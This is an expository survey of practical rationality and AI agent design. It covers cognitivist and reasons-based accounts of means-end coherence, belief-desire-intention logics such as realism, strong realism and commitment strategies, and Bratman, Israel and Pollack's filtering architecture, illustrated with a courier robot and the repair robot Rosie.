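Cognitivists try to explain the practical requirements by requirements on belief. Harman held that intending to do something involves believing one will do it. If so, means-end incoherence would be a conflict between beliefs. Bratman objected that people can be wrong about what they intend. A cognitivist can reply that a false belief about one's own intentions is irrational, but must then explain why, since false beliefs usually involve no incoherence.

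R. Jay Wallace defends a weaker version, in which someone who intends an end believes only that it is possible. If she also knows that she does not intend a necessary means, she has to conclude that the end is impossible, which contradicts her first belief. This version allows for Bratman's forgetful cyclist, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with contradictory intentions. Someone who intends to go to tonight's game and also intends not to go would believe that she might go and that she might not, and these beliefs are consistent.

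A designer could avoid mistakes about intentions by giving the courier an accurate list of them, but this makes another objection more pressing. Suppose the courier intends both deliveries but not the recharging they require. The list is excellent evidence that it does not intend to recharge. If the courier resolved the clash purely as a conflict between beliefs, it would trust the list and conclude that it will not make both deliveries. It would then always give up the end and never adopt the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection to the weakest form of cognitivism, in which intending something only rules out believing that one won't do it. I­t seems to me­

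an that cognitivists cannot explain why the courier may simply go and recharge, which is often the sensible thing to do.

### Deriving the requirements from reasons

Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord try to explain incoherence as a failure to respond to reasons. On their approach, an agent's attitudes are incoherent when at least one of them is guaranteed to be an attitude the agent should not have. This explains Jo's case well, because Jo should not intend to kill Jay.

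It works less well for ends that are merely permitted, like the optional shopping trip in the first section. Similarly, a shopper may intend to take the left one of two equally good cans of beans, know that she must put down her basket to reach it, and not intend to put the basket down, without any one of these attitudes being wrong on its own.

Lord replies that forming an intention can change one's reasons. Once the shopper intends to take the left can, she has a new reason to put down her basket. Raz describes a similar case, in which a man choosing between two equally good films has a better reason to see one of them once he has bought a ticket for it. But his reasons change there because he bought the ticket. If merely intending to see the film were enough, he could create a reason by making up his mind, which is a mild form of bootstrapping.

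Kiesewetter appeals instead to waste. Intentions take up time and attention, so there is a reason not to keep one that will come to nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument of this kind, which for the courier runs as follows:

1. The courier ought to believe that it will make both deliveries only if it intends to recharge.
2. It does not intend to recharge, and it ought to believe that it does not.
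3. So it ought to believe that it will not make both deliveries.
4. It therefore has no reason to intend both, and it has some reason not to, because the intention has costs.
5. So it ought not to intend both deliveries while not intending to recharge.

This argument covers permitted ends because it assesses the intentions together. It depends on the second step, since agents don't always know what they fail to intend. The losses may also be tiny. The shopper wastes perhaps a second of attention on the left can, which hardly seems to be what is wrong with her combination of attitudes.

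### Planning and self-governance

Bratman starts from the benefits of planning, which helps agents with limited time organise their lives and coordinate with others. But in *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), he accepts that these benefits do not fully explain why an agent should be coherent in a particular case. He adds that coherence is part of governing oneself. Someone who intends an end but refuses the means has not settled where she stands on that end, so to that extent she is not governing what she does. If we have a reason to govern ourselves, we have a reason to avoid each such lapse, not only to be coherent in general.

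This reason may not always be present. If Jo stays incoherent, Jay may live, and it is hard to see what is valuable about Jo governing himself better while he plans to murder Jay. Bratman can reply that Jo would govern himself just as well by giving up the murder. Other reasons can also outweigh this one. If someone had a stronger reason to stay incoherent, Bratman's account would imply that she should, but she would still seem to be violating a requirement.

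### Coherence as a separate kind of rationality

Alex Worsnip holds that structural and substantive rationality are both genuine and that neither reduces to the other. He thinks coherence gives us reasons to structure our deliberation in certain ways. When the courier deliberates, it should treat "deliver both without intending to recharge" as off-limits, and it can then compare the remaining combinations on their merits. This partly answers Kolodny's complaint about the wrong kind of reason, because coherence no longer has to count in favour of any particular intention.

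Worsnip's view easily accounts for permitted ends, because the clash between the shopper's attitudes is enough to make her structurally irrational even though each attitude is acceptable. But Wallace and Kiesewetter consider the position potentially unstable. If coherence is independent of the reasons for and against our attitudes, it is unclear why we should care about it. Worsnip answers that it is fitting to deliberate in a way that respects coherence, but anyone who asks why coherence matters will probably also ask why this is fitting.

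### What a wide-scope rule leaves open

A designer has an easier answer to Kolodny's question, since a courier that never takes the means to its goals will deliver nothing. She still has to choose the form of the rule. Suppose the courier intends both deliveries and believes that it must intend to recharge, but does not intend to. A narrow-scope rule makes it add the intention to recharge. This is convenient when the goal is good, but if an operator has entered the wrong goal, the courier will keep adopting means to it.

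A wide-scope rule detects the conflict but does not determine which attitude to change. The courier could add the intention to recharge, give up one delivery, or delete its belief that it needs to recharge. The designer should prevent it from deleting the belief without new evidence, because doing so won't recharge the battery. To choose between the other two options, the courier needs a separate rule for revising its intentions.

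No agent can adjust all its attitudes the instant it learns something, so a designer might allow the courier a minute to become coherent. Suppose she writes the rule as "if you have the goal and the belief at 9:00, intend the means by 9:01". At 9:01 the courier can no longer change the goal and belief it had at 9:00, so it has to intend the means even if it sensibly dropped the goal thirty seconds earlier. This makes the rule narrow-scope, which she can avoid by having the courier check at 9:01 the attitudes it has then.

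The designer has to build the check into the procedure that handles the courier's goals. Giving the courier coherence as another goal would not be enough, because a courier that takes no means to its goals would take no means to that one either. Lewis Carroll described a similar problem, in which a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but refuses to draw the conclusion. Achilles adds the premise that if the others are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts this too and still refuses, and more premises of the same kind would not help.

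## Logics of belief, goal and intention

To build such a check, a designer has to specify exactly which beliefs, goals and intentions the courier may have at the same time. Since the late 1980s, AI researchers have written such specifications as logics, which allow them to prove what follows from a specification, including unintended consequences. For example, some plausible logics imply that a patient who goes to the dentist has the goal of being in pain.

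### Worlds the agent considers possible

Most of these logics describe attitudes in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible, called its "belief worlds". If the courier does not know whether the charger is free, the charger is free in some of its belief worlds and occupied in others, so the courier has no belief either way. But all of its belief worlds contain a depot, so it believes that there is a depot.

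Goals and intentions work the same way as beliefs. An agent's goal worlds are those where things go as it has chosen. The agent has φ as a goal if φ is true in all its goal worlds, and it intends φ if φ is true in all its intention worlds. Logicians write BEL(φ), GOAL(φ) and INTEND(φ).

This satisfies two earlier requirements. No world has both φ and its negation, ¬φ, true in it, so an agent with at least one intention world cannot intend both. If φ and ψ are each true in all the intention worlds, then so is "φ and ψ", so intentions agglomerate. It is harder to say how an agent's intentions should relate to its beliefs.

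### Intention as a persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, did without separate intention worlds. They defined intention in terms of an agent's beliefs and goals over time. Each of their worlds is a single line of events running from the past into the future. An agent has a persistent goal that φ if:

1. it has the goal that φ will be true later;
2. it believes that φ is not true now; and
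3. it will not drop the goal before it believes either that φ is true or that φ will never be true.

Cohen and Levesque define an intention to act as a persistent goal of having done the action, believing just beforehand that one was about to do it. The belief requirement excludes an agent that does the action by accident. Cohen and Levesque call this degree of commitment "fanatical". They also define a relativised version, in which the agent may drop the goal if it comes to believe that a specified condition holds, for example that the customer has cancelled the order.

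They add a condition called realism, that every goal world is also a belief world. The motivation is sensible enough, since the future an agent chooses to pursue should be one that it thinks could happen. But the condition has an unwanted result:

1. Suppose an agent believes φ, so φ is true in all its belief worlds.
2. Every goal world is a belief world.
3. So φ is true in all its goal worlds, and the agent has φ as a goal.

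Under realism, an agent has everything it believes as a goal, or BEL(φ) → GOAL(φ). Anyone who believes that the sun will rise tomorrow therefore has the sunrise as a goal. Realism also leads to the side-effect problem, the false result that an agent must intend every foreseen consequence of what it intends. Suppose a patient has the goal of getting a tooth filled and believes that the filling will hurt. By realism, "if I get the filling, I will be in pain" is true in all her goal worlds. She gets the filling in all those worlds, so she is in pain in all of them, and pain is one of her goals.

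Cohen and Levesque claim that their agents need not intend the side effects they foresee, because a goal counts as an intention only if it persists. If the patient finds out tomorrow that the dentist uses anaesthetics, she can drop the goal of being in pain although she has not been in pain and does not think it impossible. So pain was never a persistent goal. Rao and Georgeff point out that this works only if she stops believing at some point that the filling will hurt. The test also seems wrong, because whether she intends the pain tonight should not depend on what she will learn about anaesthetics tomorrow.

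### Branching time

In their 1991 logic, Rao and Georgeff gave intentions their own worlds and replaced each line of events with a tree. Each tree has one past and many branches into the future, which represent the agent's options. The logic uses several trees to represent the agent's ignorance. Rao and Georgeff used this structure for Phil, the politician.

Something is optional if it is true on at least one branch from the present moment, and inevitable if it is true on all of them. For example, it is optional that John will eventually visit London and inevitable that the world will eventually end.

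They replaced realism with strong realism. Every belief world must have a goal world as a sub-world, meaning the same tree with some branches possibly cut off and everything else unchanged. Similarly, every goal world must have an intention world as a sub-world. The agent starts with everything it believes it could do, narrows this to what it wants to pursue, and then to what it commits to.

They express these relations in two axioms:

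- GOAL(α) → BEL(α)
- INTEND(α) → GOAL(α)

These axioms apply only when α is what they call an O-formula. Roughly, this is a statement about what is optional, and it may not claim that anything is inevitable, except inside a further belief, goal or intention. We can see why from a proof of the first axiom for "φ is optional":

1. Suppose φ is optional in all the agent's goal worlds.
2. Take any belief world. By strong realism, one of the goal worlds is a sub-world of it.
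3. φ is true on some branch of that goal world.
4. The goal world contains only branches of the belief world, so the belief world has that branch too.
5. So φ is optional in the belief world. Since this could have been any belief world, the agent believes that φ is optional.

This argument does not work for what is inevitable, because something can be true on every remaining branch but false on the branches that were cut. In the intention worlds of Bratman's forgetful cyclist, he stops at the bookstore on every branch, but his belief worlds also have branches where he rides straight home. He therefore intends to make the stop inevitable, but believes only that he could stop. If the axioms also covered what is inevitable, he could not have this intention without believing that he would stop, a requirement close to Harman's view.

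Another of their axioms is that an agent who intends something believes she intends it. The axiom suits a courier that has an accurate list of its intentions better than it suits people, who can be wrong about what they intend.

### The dentist's patient, world by world

Rao and Georgeff use the dental patient example to show that their logic avoids the side-effect problem. Their model has one belief world, b1, two goal worlds, g1 and g2, and two intention worlds, i1 and i2. We can make the model concrete by supposing that the patient has a choice of two dentists.

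| World | Branch: first dentist | Branch: second dentist | Branch: stay at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | filling, pain | filling, pain | no filling, no pain |
| g1 | filling, pain | filling, pain | cut |
| g2 | filling, no pain | filling, no pain | cut |
| i1 | filling, pain | cut | cut |
| i2 | filling, no pain | cut | cut |

This model satisfies strong realism. The only belief world, b1, has g1 as a sub-world, and the goal worlds g1 and g2 have i1 and i2 as theirs.

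In b1, she is in pain on every branch where she gets the filling, so she believes that a filling inevitably hurts. She gets the filling on every branch of both i1 and i2, so she intends to get it. She is in pain in i1 but not in i2, so she does not intend to be in pain. Pain is not one of her goals either, because of g2. Strong realism allows this model because it requires a goal world for every belief world but not the reverse, so g2 need not match anything she believes possible. Cohen and Levesque's condition would require us to remove g2, and pain would become a goal again.

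She still believes that it will hurt and can use this belief in planning. Rao and Georgeff suggest that she might take a strong painkiller with her.

However, g2 is a strange world to include, because she believes that painless fillings never happen and so does not think she might get that future. It seems to be a technical device for recording that she does not care about the pain. The logic permits such a world but has no rule for when to include it. An agent with only the worlds b1, g1 and i1 satisfies the same axioms but intends to be in pain.

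The same technique lets an agent intend an end without intending the means it believes necessary. Rao and Georgeff prove that an agent can intend φ, believe that φ inevitably brings ψ with it, and not intend ψ. The proof requires that ψ does not follow from φ by logic alone, but ψ can be either a side effect of φ or a means to it. Let φ be the delivery of both parcels and let ψ be recharging. If we add a world in which the courier makes both deliveries without recharging, the courier intends the deliveries, believes that they require recharging, and does not intend to recharge. This courier is means-end incoherent, but it satisfies all of Rao and Georgeff's axioms. To rule it out, we would need another axiom that distinguishes means from side effects.

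### Comparing the three kinds of realism

In this notation, Bratman's asymmetry thesis is that INTEND(φ) → ¬BEL(¬φ) should be valid and INTEND(φ) → BEL(φ) should not. Rao and Georgeff extended the thesis to goals, which gives nine principles in all. Three of them say that certain attitudes must not conflict:

- INTEND(φ) → ¬BEL(¬φ)
- INTEND(φ) → ¬GOAL(¬φ)
- GOAL(φ) → ¬BEL(¬φ)

Under the other six, having one attitude should not force the agent to have another. Fasli (2001), in *Heterogeneous BDI Agents I*, repeats Rao and Georgeff's later comparison of how well three kinds of realism meet all nine. She leaves out the branches, so we can describe each kind by how the three sets of worlds overlap. In realism, every intention world is a goal world and every goal world is a belief world. Strong realism reverses this, so every belief world is a goal world and every goal world is an intention world.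 Weak realism requires only that any two of the sets share at least one world.

All three kinds make the three formulas above valid. They differ on the other six, none of which should be valid:

| Formula | Realism | Strong realism | Weak realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEL(φ) → GOAL(φ) | valid | not valid | not valid |
| BEL(φ) → INTEND(φ) | valid | not valid | not valid |
| GOAL(φ) → INTEND(φ) | valid | not valid | not valid |
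| INTEND(φ) → BEL(φ) | not valid | valid | not valid |
| INTEND(φ) → GOAL(φ) | not valid | valid | not valid |
| GOAL(φ) → BEL(φ) | not valid | valid | not valid |

Side effects that the agent merely believes will follow are a problem only for realism. Under strong and weak realism, an agent can intend φ and believe that φ implies ψ without intending ψ.

The fourth row makes strong realism look worse than it is. Fasli notes that INTEND(φ) → BEL(φ) should be read to mean that an agent who intends φ believes φ is achievable. This still goes beyond Bratman's thesis, since an agent might intend something without being sure it is achievable. In *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) accept that their first logic models only a weak form of the thesis, while Cohen and Levesque's models some aspects of it faithfully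 but does not solve all the side-effect problems. Rao and Georgeff therefore try to combine the two approaches.

The difference matters when a courier doesn't know whether the charger is free. It can make both deliveries if the charger is free but not if it is occupied. Under strong realism, the courier cannot intend to make both deliveries, because some of its belief worlds have no branch where it succeeds. It can still intend to join the queue, which it can do in either case. Under weak realism, it may intend to make both deliveries as long as it believes success is possible. Fasli calls agents that follow strong realism cautious and thinks they would suit air traffic control. She wants bolder agents for jobs like stock trading.

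Weak realism meets all nine principles, partly because it requires little. For intentions and beliefs, it requires only that everything the agent intends and everything it believes be true together in at least one world. Bratman calls this *strong* consistency. Like the earlier rule that forbids only what has probability zero, this condition lets an agent intend things it has almost no chance of achieving.

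Fasli also proposes four conditions between realism and weak realism. In the one she calls R4, everything an agent intends is also one of its goals, but its goals need only be consistent with its beliefs. R4 handles side effects as well as weak realism does and fails just one of the nine principles, because it makes INTEND(φ) → GOAL(φ) valid. If we define an intention as a goal the agent has committed to, this formula should be valid anyway, so R4 may be the best of these conditions for our purposes. But it is just as lenient as weak realism about small chances.

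### How long an intention lasts

So far the axioms describe a single moment. Rao and Georgeff add commitment strategies, which are rules about when an agent may drop an intention. Let F stand for "inevitably, φ will eventually be true". Each strategy is an axiom of the form

INTEND(F) → inevitable(INTEND(F) until X),

and the strategies differ in X:

| Strategy | X, the point at which the agent may stop |
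|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(φ) |
| Single-minded | BEL(φ) or ¬BEL(optional: eventually φ) |
| Open-minded | BEL(φ) or ¬GOAL(optional: eventually φ) |

Suppose the courier intends to deliver both parcels and the charger breaks down. A blindly committed courier keeps its intention until it believes it has made both deliveries. A single-minded one may also drop the intention once it stops believing it can make both. An open-minded one may drop it when making both deliveries is no longer its goal, perhaps because a customer has cancelled. The breakdown also allows the open-minded courier to drop the intention, because by the belief-goal axiom it can't have a possible success as a goal without believing that success is possible.

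An agent can use different strategies for ends and means. Rao and Georgeff are particularly interested in an agent that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means, so it can change what it is aiming for but doesn't keep rethinking how to get there.

They prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded. The proof uses the axiom of "no infinite deferral", under which an agent eventually gives up every intention. It also relies on a definition of "until" in which "P until Q" is true if either Q happens at some point and P holds up to then, or Q never happens and P holds forever.

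1. Suppose the agent intends F.
2. By blind commitment, on every branch it intends F until it believes φ.
3. So on each branch, either it believes φ at some point, or it intends F forever.
4. By no infinite deferral, it does not intend F forever on any branch.
5. So on every branch, it believes φ at some point.

The conclusion is only that the agent will *believe* it has succeeded. To conclude that it will actually succeed, Rao and Georgeff assume that the agent is competent, meaning that all its beliefs are true. They admit that real agents often can't easily satisfy this assumption, because it covers beliefs about the future.

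With or without that assumption, the theorem guarantees nothing about a real robot. If the charger has broken down for good, a blindly committed courier can either intend both deliveries forever, which violates one axiom, or come to believe falsely that it has made them. The theorem shows only that its designer cannot build a blindly committed courier that satisfies both axioms and always has true beliefs unless she can ensure that it succeeds.

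The corresponding theorems for the other strategies also assume that the single-minded agent keeps believing success is possible until it believes it has succeeded, and that the open-minded agent keeps success as a goal until then. Rao and Georgeff point out that an agent cannot guarantee this itself. They also note that none of these proofs uses their axiom that an agent attempts any basic action it intends to do now, so the results would also hold for an agent that never acted on its intentions.

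They therefore prove a further theorem about a single-minded agent that only does what it intends. They assume that if the agent believes some action could leave it on course for success, then it can still believe this after the action. Such an agent will also come to believe that it has succeeded.

Rao and Georgeff's logic deals with a problem that Drew McDermott described in 1982. A hero plans to rescue Little Nell from an oncoming train, infers from his plan that she will be safe, and then drops the plan because she no longer seems to need rescuing. Rao and Georgeff's agent believes that it will succeed if it keeps acting on its intentions, but it can also infer that it may fail if it stops, so its expectation of success gives it no reason to give up.

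### Agents that know and intend too much

All these logics assume that agents are ideal reasoners. In Rao and Georgeff's, an agent believes every truth of logic, has every such truth as a goal and intends every one of them, simply because these truths hold in all worlds. This is part of the problem called logical omniscience. It also means that the agent's goals and intentions are closed under their own implications:

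INTEND(φ) and INTEND(φ → ψ) → INTEND(ψ)

Suppose that ψ follows logically from φ. Then φ → ψ is a truth of logic, so the agent intends it, and if it also intends φ, it must intend ψ. "My tooth is filled" implies "My tooth is filled or Parliament burns down", so the patient who intends the first must also intend the second. The countermodel showed that she need not intend a consequence she merely believes in, but there is no such countermodel when the consequence follows by logic. *Pro-attitudes*, part of a survey of agent theories, notes this parallel between side effects and logical omniscience.

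For beliefs, one can defend omniscience as an idealisation. People fail to believe some of the consequences of their beliefs, but perhaps a perfect reasoner would believe them all. Khaitovich and Özgün argue that this defence does not work for intentions. Some failures to intend a consequence come from ignorance, as when someone intends to keep to a vegan diet but not to avoid cysteine, because she doesn't know what cysteine is. But the dental patient already knows about the pain, and better reasoning wouldn't make her intend it.

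Rao and Georgeff mention a partial remedy, the minimal models of the logician Brian Chellas. These models do not require that agents intend all truths of logic or that their intentions be closed under implication. But the models still treat logically equivalent statements alike.

The axioms also don't give a designer a way to compute anything. An agent might have to check what is true on every branch of infinitely many infinite trees. Rao and Georgeff (1995) report that critics questioned the value of studying such logics because they had no complete axiomatisations and were not efficiently computable. (An axiomatisation is complete if one can derive every valid formula from it.) Other critics asked whether an agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions at all, or whether it needs more than these three.

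The 1991 logic also covers only how agents keep and drop intentions, not how they form them. If an agent has a choice of actions at the present moment, it cannot act intentionally until it has deliberated and chosen one. Rao and Georgeff suggest treating deliberation as an action the agent can choose, or having the agent pick one of its intended actions arbitrarily.

### Beliefs and desires by degree

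An agent that is unsure whether its goals are achievable might do better with degrees of belief. In *Belief-Goal Relationships in Possibilistic Goal Generation*, da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi use possibility theory to represent these degrees. Each world has a degree of possibility from 0 to 1, and at least one world has degree 1. Unlike probabilities, degrees of possibility need not add up to 1. If an agent knows nothing about the charger, "free" and "occupied" both have possibility 1.

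An agent believes φ to the extent that it considers worlds without φ impossible:

B(φ) = 1 − (the highest possibility of any world where φ is false)

In their example, Dr. Gent has had a paper accepted at a conference in Lisbon, and his co-author, who had promised to present it, now says that he can't go. The co-author often changes his mind, so Dr. Gent trusts him only to degree 0.75. The possibility that the co-author can go drops to 0.25, so Dr. Gent believes to degree 0.75 that he can't.

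Desires depend partly on beliefs. Dr. Gent has a rule that if the paper is accepted and his co-author is unavailable, he wants to present it himself. He believes that both conditions hold to degree 0.75, so he wants to go to the same degree. Each world has a utility equal to the degree of the strongest such rule whose desire it fulfils, and the agent desires φ to the extent that *every* φ-world is desirable:

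J(φ) = the lowest utility of any world where φ is true

Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi report that their model avoids the side-effect problem. Under their definition of desire, the dental patient's desire for pain is 0, because there are worlds where she is in pain without getting the filling, and these have no utility for her. Rao and Georgeff needed an extra world with a painless filling, but this model only needs one with pain and no filling.

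The definition also has some odd results. Every world with a filling and pain is also a world with a filling, so she desires the filling with pain at least as much as the filling. Similarly, Dr. Gent desires to present his paper without having paid the registration fee. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi accept such desires as legitimate, even if they are naive or unrealisable, and deal with them when goals are chosen.

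An agent chooses its goals by considering the sets of desires that are most possible given its beliefs and picking the most desirable of those sets. Two desires can be logically compatible and still not appear together in any of the most possible sets, like the courier's two deliveries when it believes it can't recharge.

This makes the agent very cautious. Suppose someone whom the courier trusts to degree 0.8 tells it that the charger is occupied. The possibility of making both deliveries falls to 0.2, while the possibility of making only one remains 1. Even if the courier has a separate and much stronger desire to make both, it will settle for one. A courier that maximizes expected utility might still recharge first, depending on what the parcels are worth. The possibilistic model also does not add utilities together. Unless the designer writes a separate rule for making both deliveries,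 a world with both is worth no more to the courier than one with only the parcel it wants more.

### What the agent is trying to decide

In the logics with intention worlds, an agent's intentions depend only on which worlds are in the set, so if two statements are true in exactly the same worlds, an agent that intends one also intends the other. Khaitovich and Özgün think this is wrong. In one of their examples, a patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment, and with treatment his chance of losing them is 50%. When he agrees to the treatment, he intends to have a 50% chance of saving his teeth, but he does not intend to have a 50% chance of losing them. We can't separate these two statements by adding a world, as we did with the painless filling, because they are true in exactly the same worlds.

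A hyperintensional logic can distinguish statements that are true in the same worlds. Some earlier logics do this by limiting which statements an agent is aware of, but that doesn't solve the side-effect problem, because the patient is aware that he may lose his teeth. Khaitovich and Özgün explain his attitude by what he can control. He can lower the risk by taking the treatment, but he can do nothing about the risk that remains.

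Khaitovich and Özgün build on a theory by Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein, in which an agent's intentions have to address its decision problem, the question of what to do. Beddor and Goldstein represent a decision problem as a division of the possible worlds into alternative solutions. This stops an agent from intending many side effects, but the theory can't distinguish two simple statements that are true in the same worlds. Khaitovich and Özgün illustrate this with a ticket clerk who has tickets for 48 trains. A customer asks for train (2;13), which the clerk knows leaves from platform 2 at 13:00. The clerk intends to sell a ticket for train (2;13) but doesn't intend to sell one for a 13:00 departure, because the time has nothing to do with finding the right ticket. On Beddor and Goldstein's theory, the clerk has to intend both.

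Khaitovich and Özgün therefore treat decision problems as basic objects with no internal structure, and specify separately which statements are partial solutions to each problem. An agent intends φ if

1. φ is true in all its intention worlds, and
2. φ is a partial solution to the problem that the agent is working on.

They assume that the agent's intention worlds are among those compatible with what it knows. This resembles the condition that caused trouble for Cohen and Levesque, but the second clause makes it less harmful here. The sun rises in all the agent's intention worlds, but the agent doesn't intend the sunrise because the sunrise doesn't solve the agent's problem. Similarly, the dental patient no longer has to intend that either her tooth be filled or Parliament burn down.

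The logic keeps agglomeration and the ban on contradictory intentions. Under its restricted consequence rule, an agent that intends ψ also intends φ if ψ necessarily implies φ and φ is a partial solution to the agent's problem. Suppose the courier's problem is how to deliver both parcels, which includes whether to recharge but not whether another robot has to wait. If making both deliveries necessarily involves recharging and making the other robot wait, a courier that intends to make them must also intend to recharge but need not intend to make the robot wait. Rao and Georgeff's axioms could not distinguish between these two consequences.

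But the designer has to draw this distinction herself when she specifies what counts as a partial solution. If she included everything the dental patient considers when deciding whether to go, she would include the pain, and the patient would again intend it. She should include only what the patient can control, but Khaitovich and Özgün leave a formal account of control for later work.

The logic's axioms are provably complete. However, it has no separate operator for belief, so it can't express the requirement that an agent's intentions fit its beliefs. It also describes only a single moment, so it can't express commitment strategies.

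## Filtering options and reconsidering plans

A logic can rule out combinations of attitudes, but a robot also needs a procedure for reasoning while the world changes around it. The simplest procedure is a loop:

1. Observe the world.
2. Update beliefs.
3. Deliberate and settle on an intention.
4. Plan how to carry it out.
5. Execute the plan, then start again.

Suppose the courier robot sees at 9:00 that the charger is free. It deliberates for one minute and plans for two, and at 9:03 it enters the one-way lane to the charger. But another robot docked at 9:01, so the plan was already out of date when the courier started moving, and the courier is now stuck in a queue.

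Bratman and colleagues found the same weakness in the planning programs of the 1980s. Most of them made a complete plan before executing any of it, and assumed that nothing would change in the meantime. Some could monitor a plan and make a new one if it failed, but they assumed that the world stood still while they replanned. Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, adds that while an agent deliberates, new options may appear, old ones may vanish, and the value of each may change. (This is Martha Pollack, Bratman's co-author, and not John Pollock, who built OSCAR.)

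The loop has another weakness in its last step, because the courier executes the whole plan without looking up. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, use a loop that executes one action at a time:

1. Observe the world and update beliefs.
2. Decide whether to reconsider.
3. If so, generate options, choose intentions, and make a new plan if the old one no longer suits them.
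4. Execute the next action of the plan, then start again.

The commitment strategies in the previous section specify when an agent may drop an intention, but not when it should spend time deciding whether to drop it. If the courier spent three minutes reconsidering before every action, a plan with 20 actions would take an hour of thinking, but if it never reconsidered, it would keep driving towards a charger that it could see was occupied.

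### The 1988 architecture

The design that Bratman, Israel and Pollack published in 1988 saves time by using the plans an agent already has to limit what it thinks about. Researchers later named it IRMA, for Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. An IRMA agent stores its beliefs, its desires, its plans and a library of plan recipes. Five components do the reasoning:

| Component | What enters | What leaves |
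|---|---|---|
| Means-end reasoner | A partial plan | Options for filling in the plan |
| Opportunity analyser | Changes the agent has noticed in its surroundings | Options that are not means to anything it already intends |
| Compatibility filter | Options from either source, and the agent's existing plans | Options that fit those plans |
| Filter override | The same options | Incompatible options that seem important enough to consider anyway |
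| Deliberation | Options that passed the filter or triggered the override | Intentions, which become part of the agent's plans |

Suppose the courier has 10 units of charge. It intends to deliver parcel A by 11:00 and then drive to a workshop for maintenance, but it has not chosen a route. The means-end reasoner can work on this gap at any time, but must fill it before the courier has to leave, or the courier will be means-end incoherent. It proposes the river road and the canal path, which use 6 units each, and the hill road, which uses 7. The trip to the workshop uses another 4, so the compatibility filter removes the hill road. The courier then deliberates between the remaining two routes and adopts one as an intention.

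Meanwhile, a dispatcher offers the courier parcel C, which is worth 16 and is due across town at 11:00. The opportunity analyser proposes delivering C, although this would not help with anything the courier already intends. (It also proposes ways to avoid unexpected threats, such as a detour around a flood.) The courier cannot deliver both A and C on time, so delivering C fails the compatibility filter.

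The override checks each option in parallel with the filter. Suppose one of its conditions is that a new parcel is worth over 5 more than the current one. A is worth 10, so C triggers the override, and the courier deliberates between A and C. It may still keep A. If C were worth only 12, the courier would not consider it further.

An agent also drops a plan when it discovers that it can no longer carry it out, and this may start new deliberation. If the plan was a means to another, as taking the river road was to delivering A, the larger plan has a gap again and the means-end reasoner looks for another way to fill it. If the plan was not a means to anything else, the desire behind it may remain, and the agent may act on that desire when a new opportunity comes up. Bratman and colleagues leave open how an agent should monitor its plans for such failures.

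### What a cheap filter gets wrong

The filter saves much time only if checking an option is much faster than deliberating about it. Suppose the courier has 30 options and needs a minute to deliberate about each. If the filter takes one second per option and lets three through, the courier needs three and a half minutes instead of thirty. If the filter took 50 seconds per option, the courier would need 28 minutes and save only two.

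One way to limit the computation the filter needs is to have it check only for certain kinds of conflict. For example, it could rule out just the options whose time and place conflict with something the agent already intends. Bratman and colleagues point out that for an important class of cases, a known algorithm can do this without the computation growing explosively as the number of plans increases.

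A filter that does little computation will make mistakes, though. A "leaky" filter lets through options that are incompatible with the agent's plans. If the courier's filter checked only the timetable, it would let through a delivery of A at ten and one of B at eleven, even though together they take 11 units of charge. At best, the courier would waste time deliberating about an option it can't take. If its deliberation also failed to check the charge, it would end up with inconsistent intentions.

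A "clogged" filter blocks options that are compatible with the agent's plans. The same timetable check might stop the courier from collecting a letter at A's address because the collection overlaps with the delivery, even though the courier can do both at the door. The courier then misses a good opportunity unless the letter triggers the override.

### Rosie and the broken screen

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when an incompatible option triggers its override, and bold when such an option does not. They distinguish several situations according to what deliberation leads to, or would have led to, and whether it is worth the time. Their two tables combine into one:

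| Situation | Passes the filter? | Triggers the override? | Does deliberation change the plan, or would it have? | Is deliberation worth its cost? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Caution pays |
| 1b | No | Yes | Yes | No | Caution doesn't pay |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No | Caution doesn't pay |
| 3 | No | No | No | No | Boldness pays |
| 4a | No | No | Yes | Yes | Boldness doesn't pay |
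| 4b | No | No | Yes | No | Boldness pays |
| 5 | Yes | – | – | – | Ordinary deliberation |

The example for the first six rows is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has to fix a terminal with a faulty display. She assumes the picture tube has burnt out, as tubes often do, and takes a replacement with her.

In three versions of the story, she is cautious and reconsiders when she arrives:

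- She finds that someone has turned the contrast off. She drops her plan and turns it up, which is so much cheaper than a new tube that the deliberation was worth it (1a).
- She finds that she could repair the old tube. After a complicated comparison, she decides to repair it, which is slightly better than replacing it. But she could have replaced it at once and moved on to her next job sooner (1b).
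- She could repair the old tube, but it is likely to break down again soon. She deliberates and then replaces it as planned, so she has gained nothing (2).

In the other three, there is a spare tube of a slightly different kind at the site, and she is bold and installs the one she brought:

- Her own tube is better, so she would have kept to her plan anyway (3).
- The spare is slightly better, and she could have worked this out easily without holding up her other work (4a).
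- The spare is slightly better, but working this out would have kept her from something important (4b).

An option can be better and still not be worth considering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that replacing the tube is worth 10 and that deliberating lowers the value of whatever Rosie does next by 3. If repairing the tube is worth 12, deliberating and then repairing it comes to 9, so she would have done better to replace it without deliberating. If turning up the contrast is worth 18, deliberating and then doing that comes to 15, well above the 10 from replacing the tube. For the same reason, Bratman and colleagues don't criticise Rosie for passing over the slightly better spare when she had something important to do.

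### Why some deliberation will always be wasted

Ideally, an agent would deliberate about an incompatible option exactly when doing so would lead to a change worth the cost. Bratman and colleagues say that no architecture can guarantee this. In a footnote, they add that such an agent would be odd even if it were possible:

1. Suppose an option triggers the override exactly when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change.
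2. Then whenever an option triggers it, that option is better than the current intention.
3. So the agent could adopt the option at once, without deliberating.

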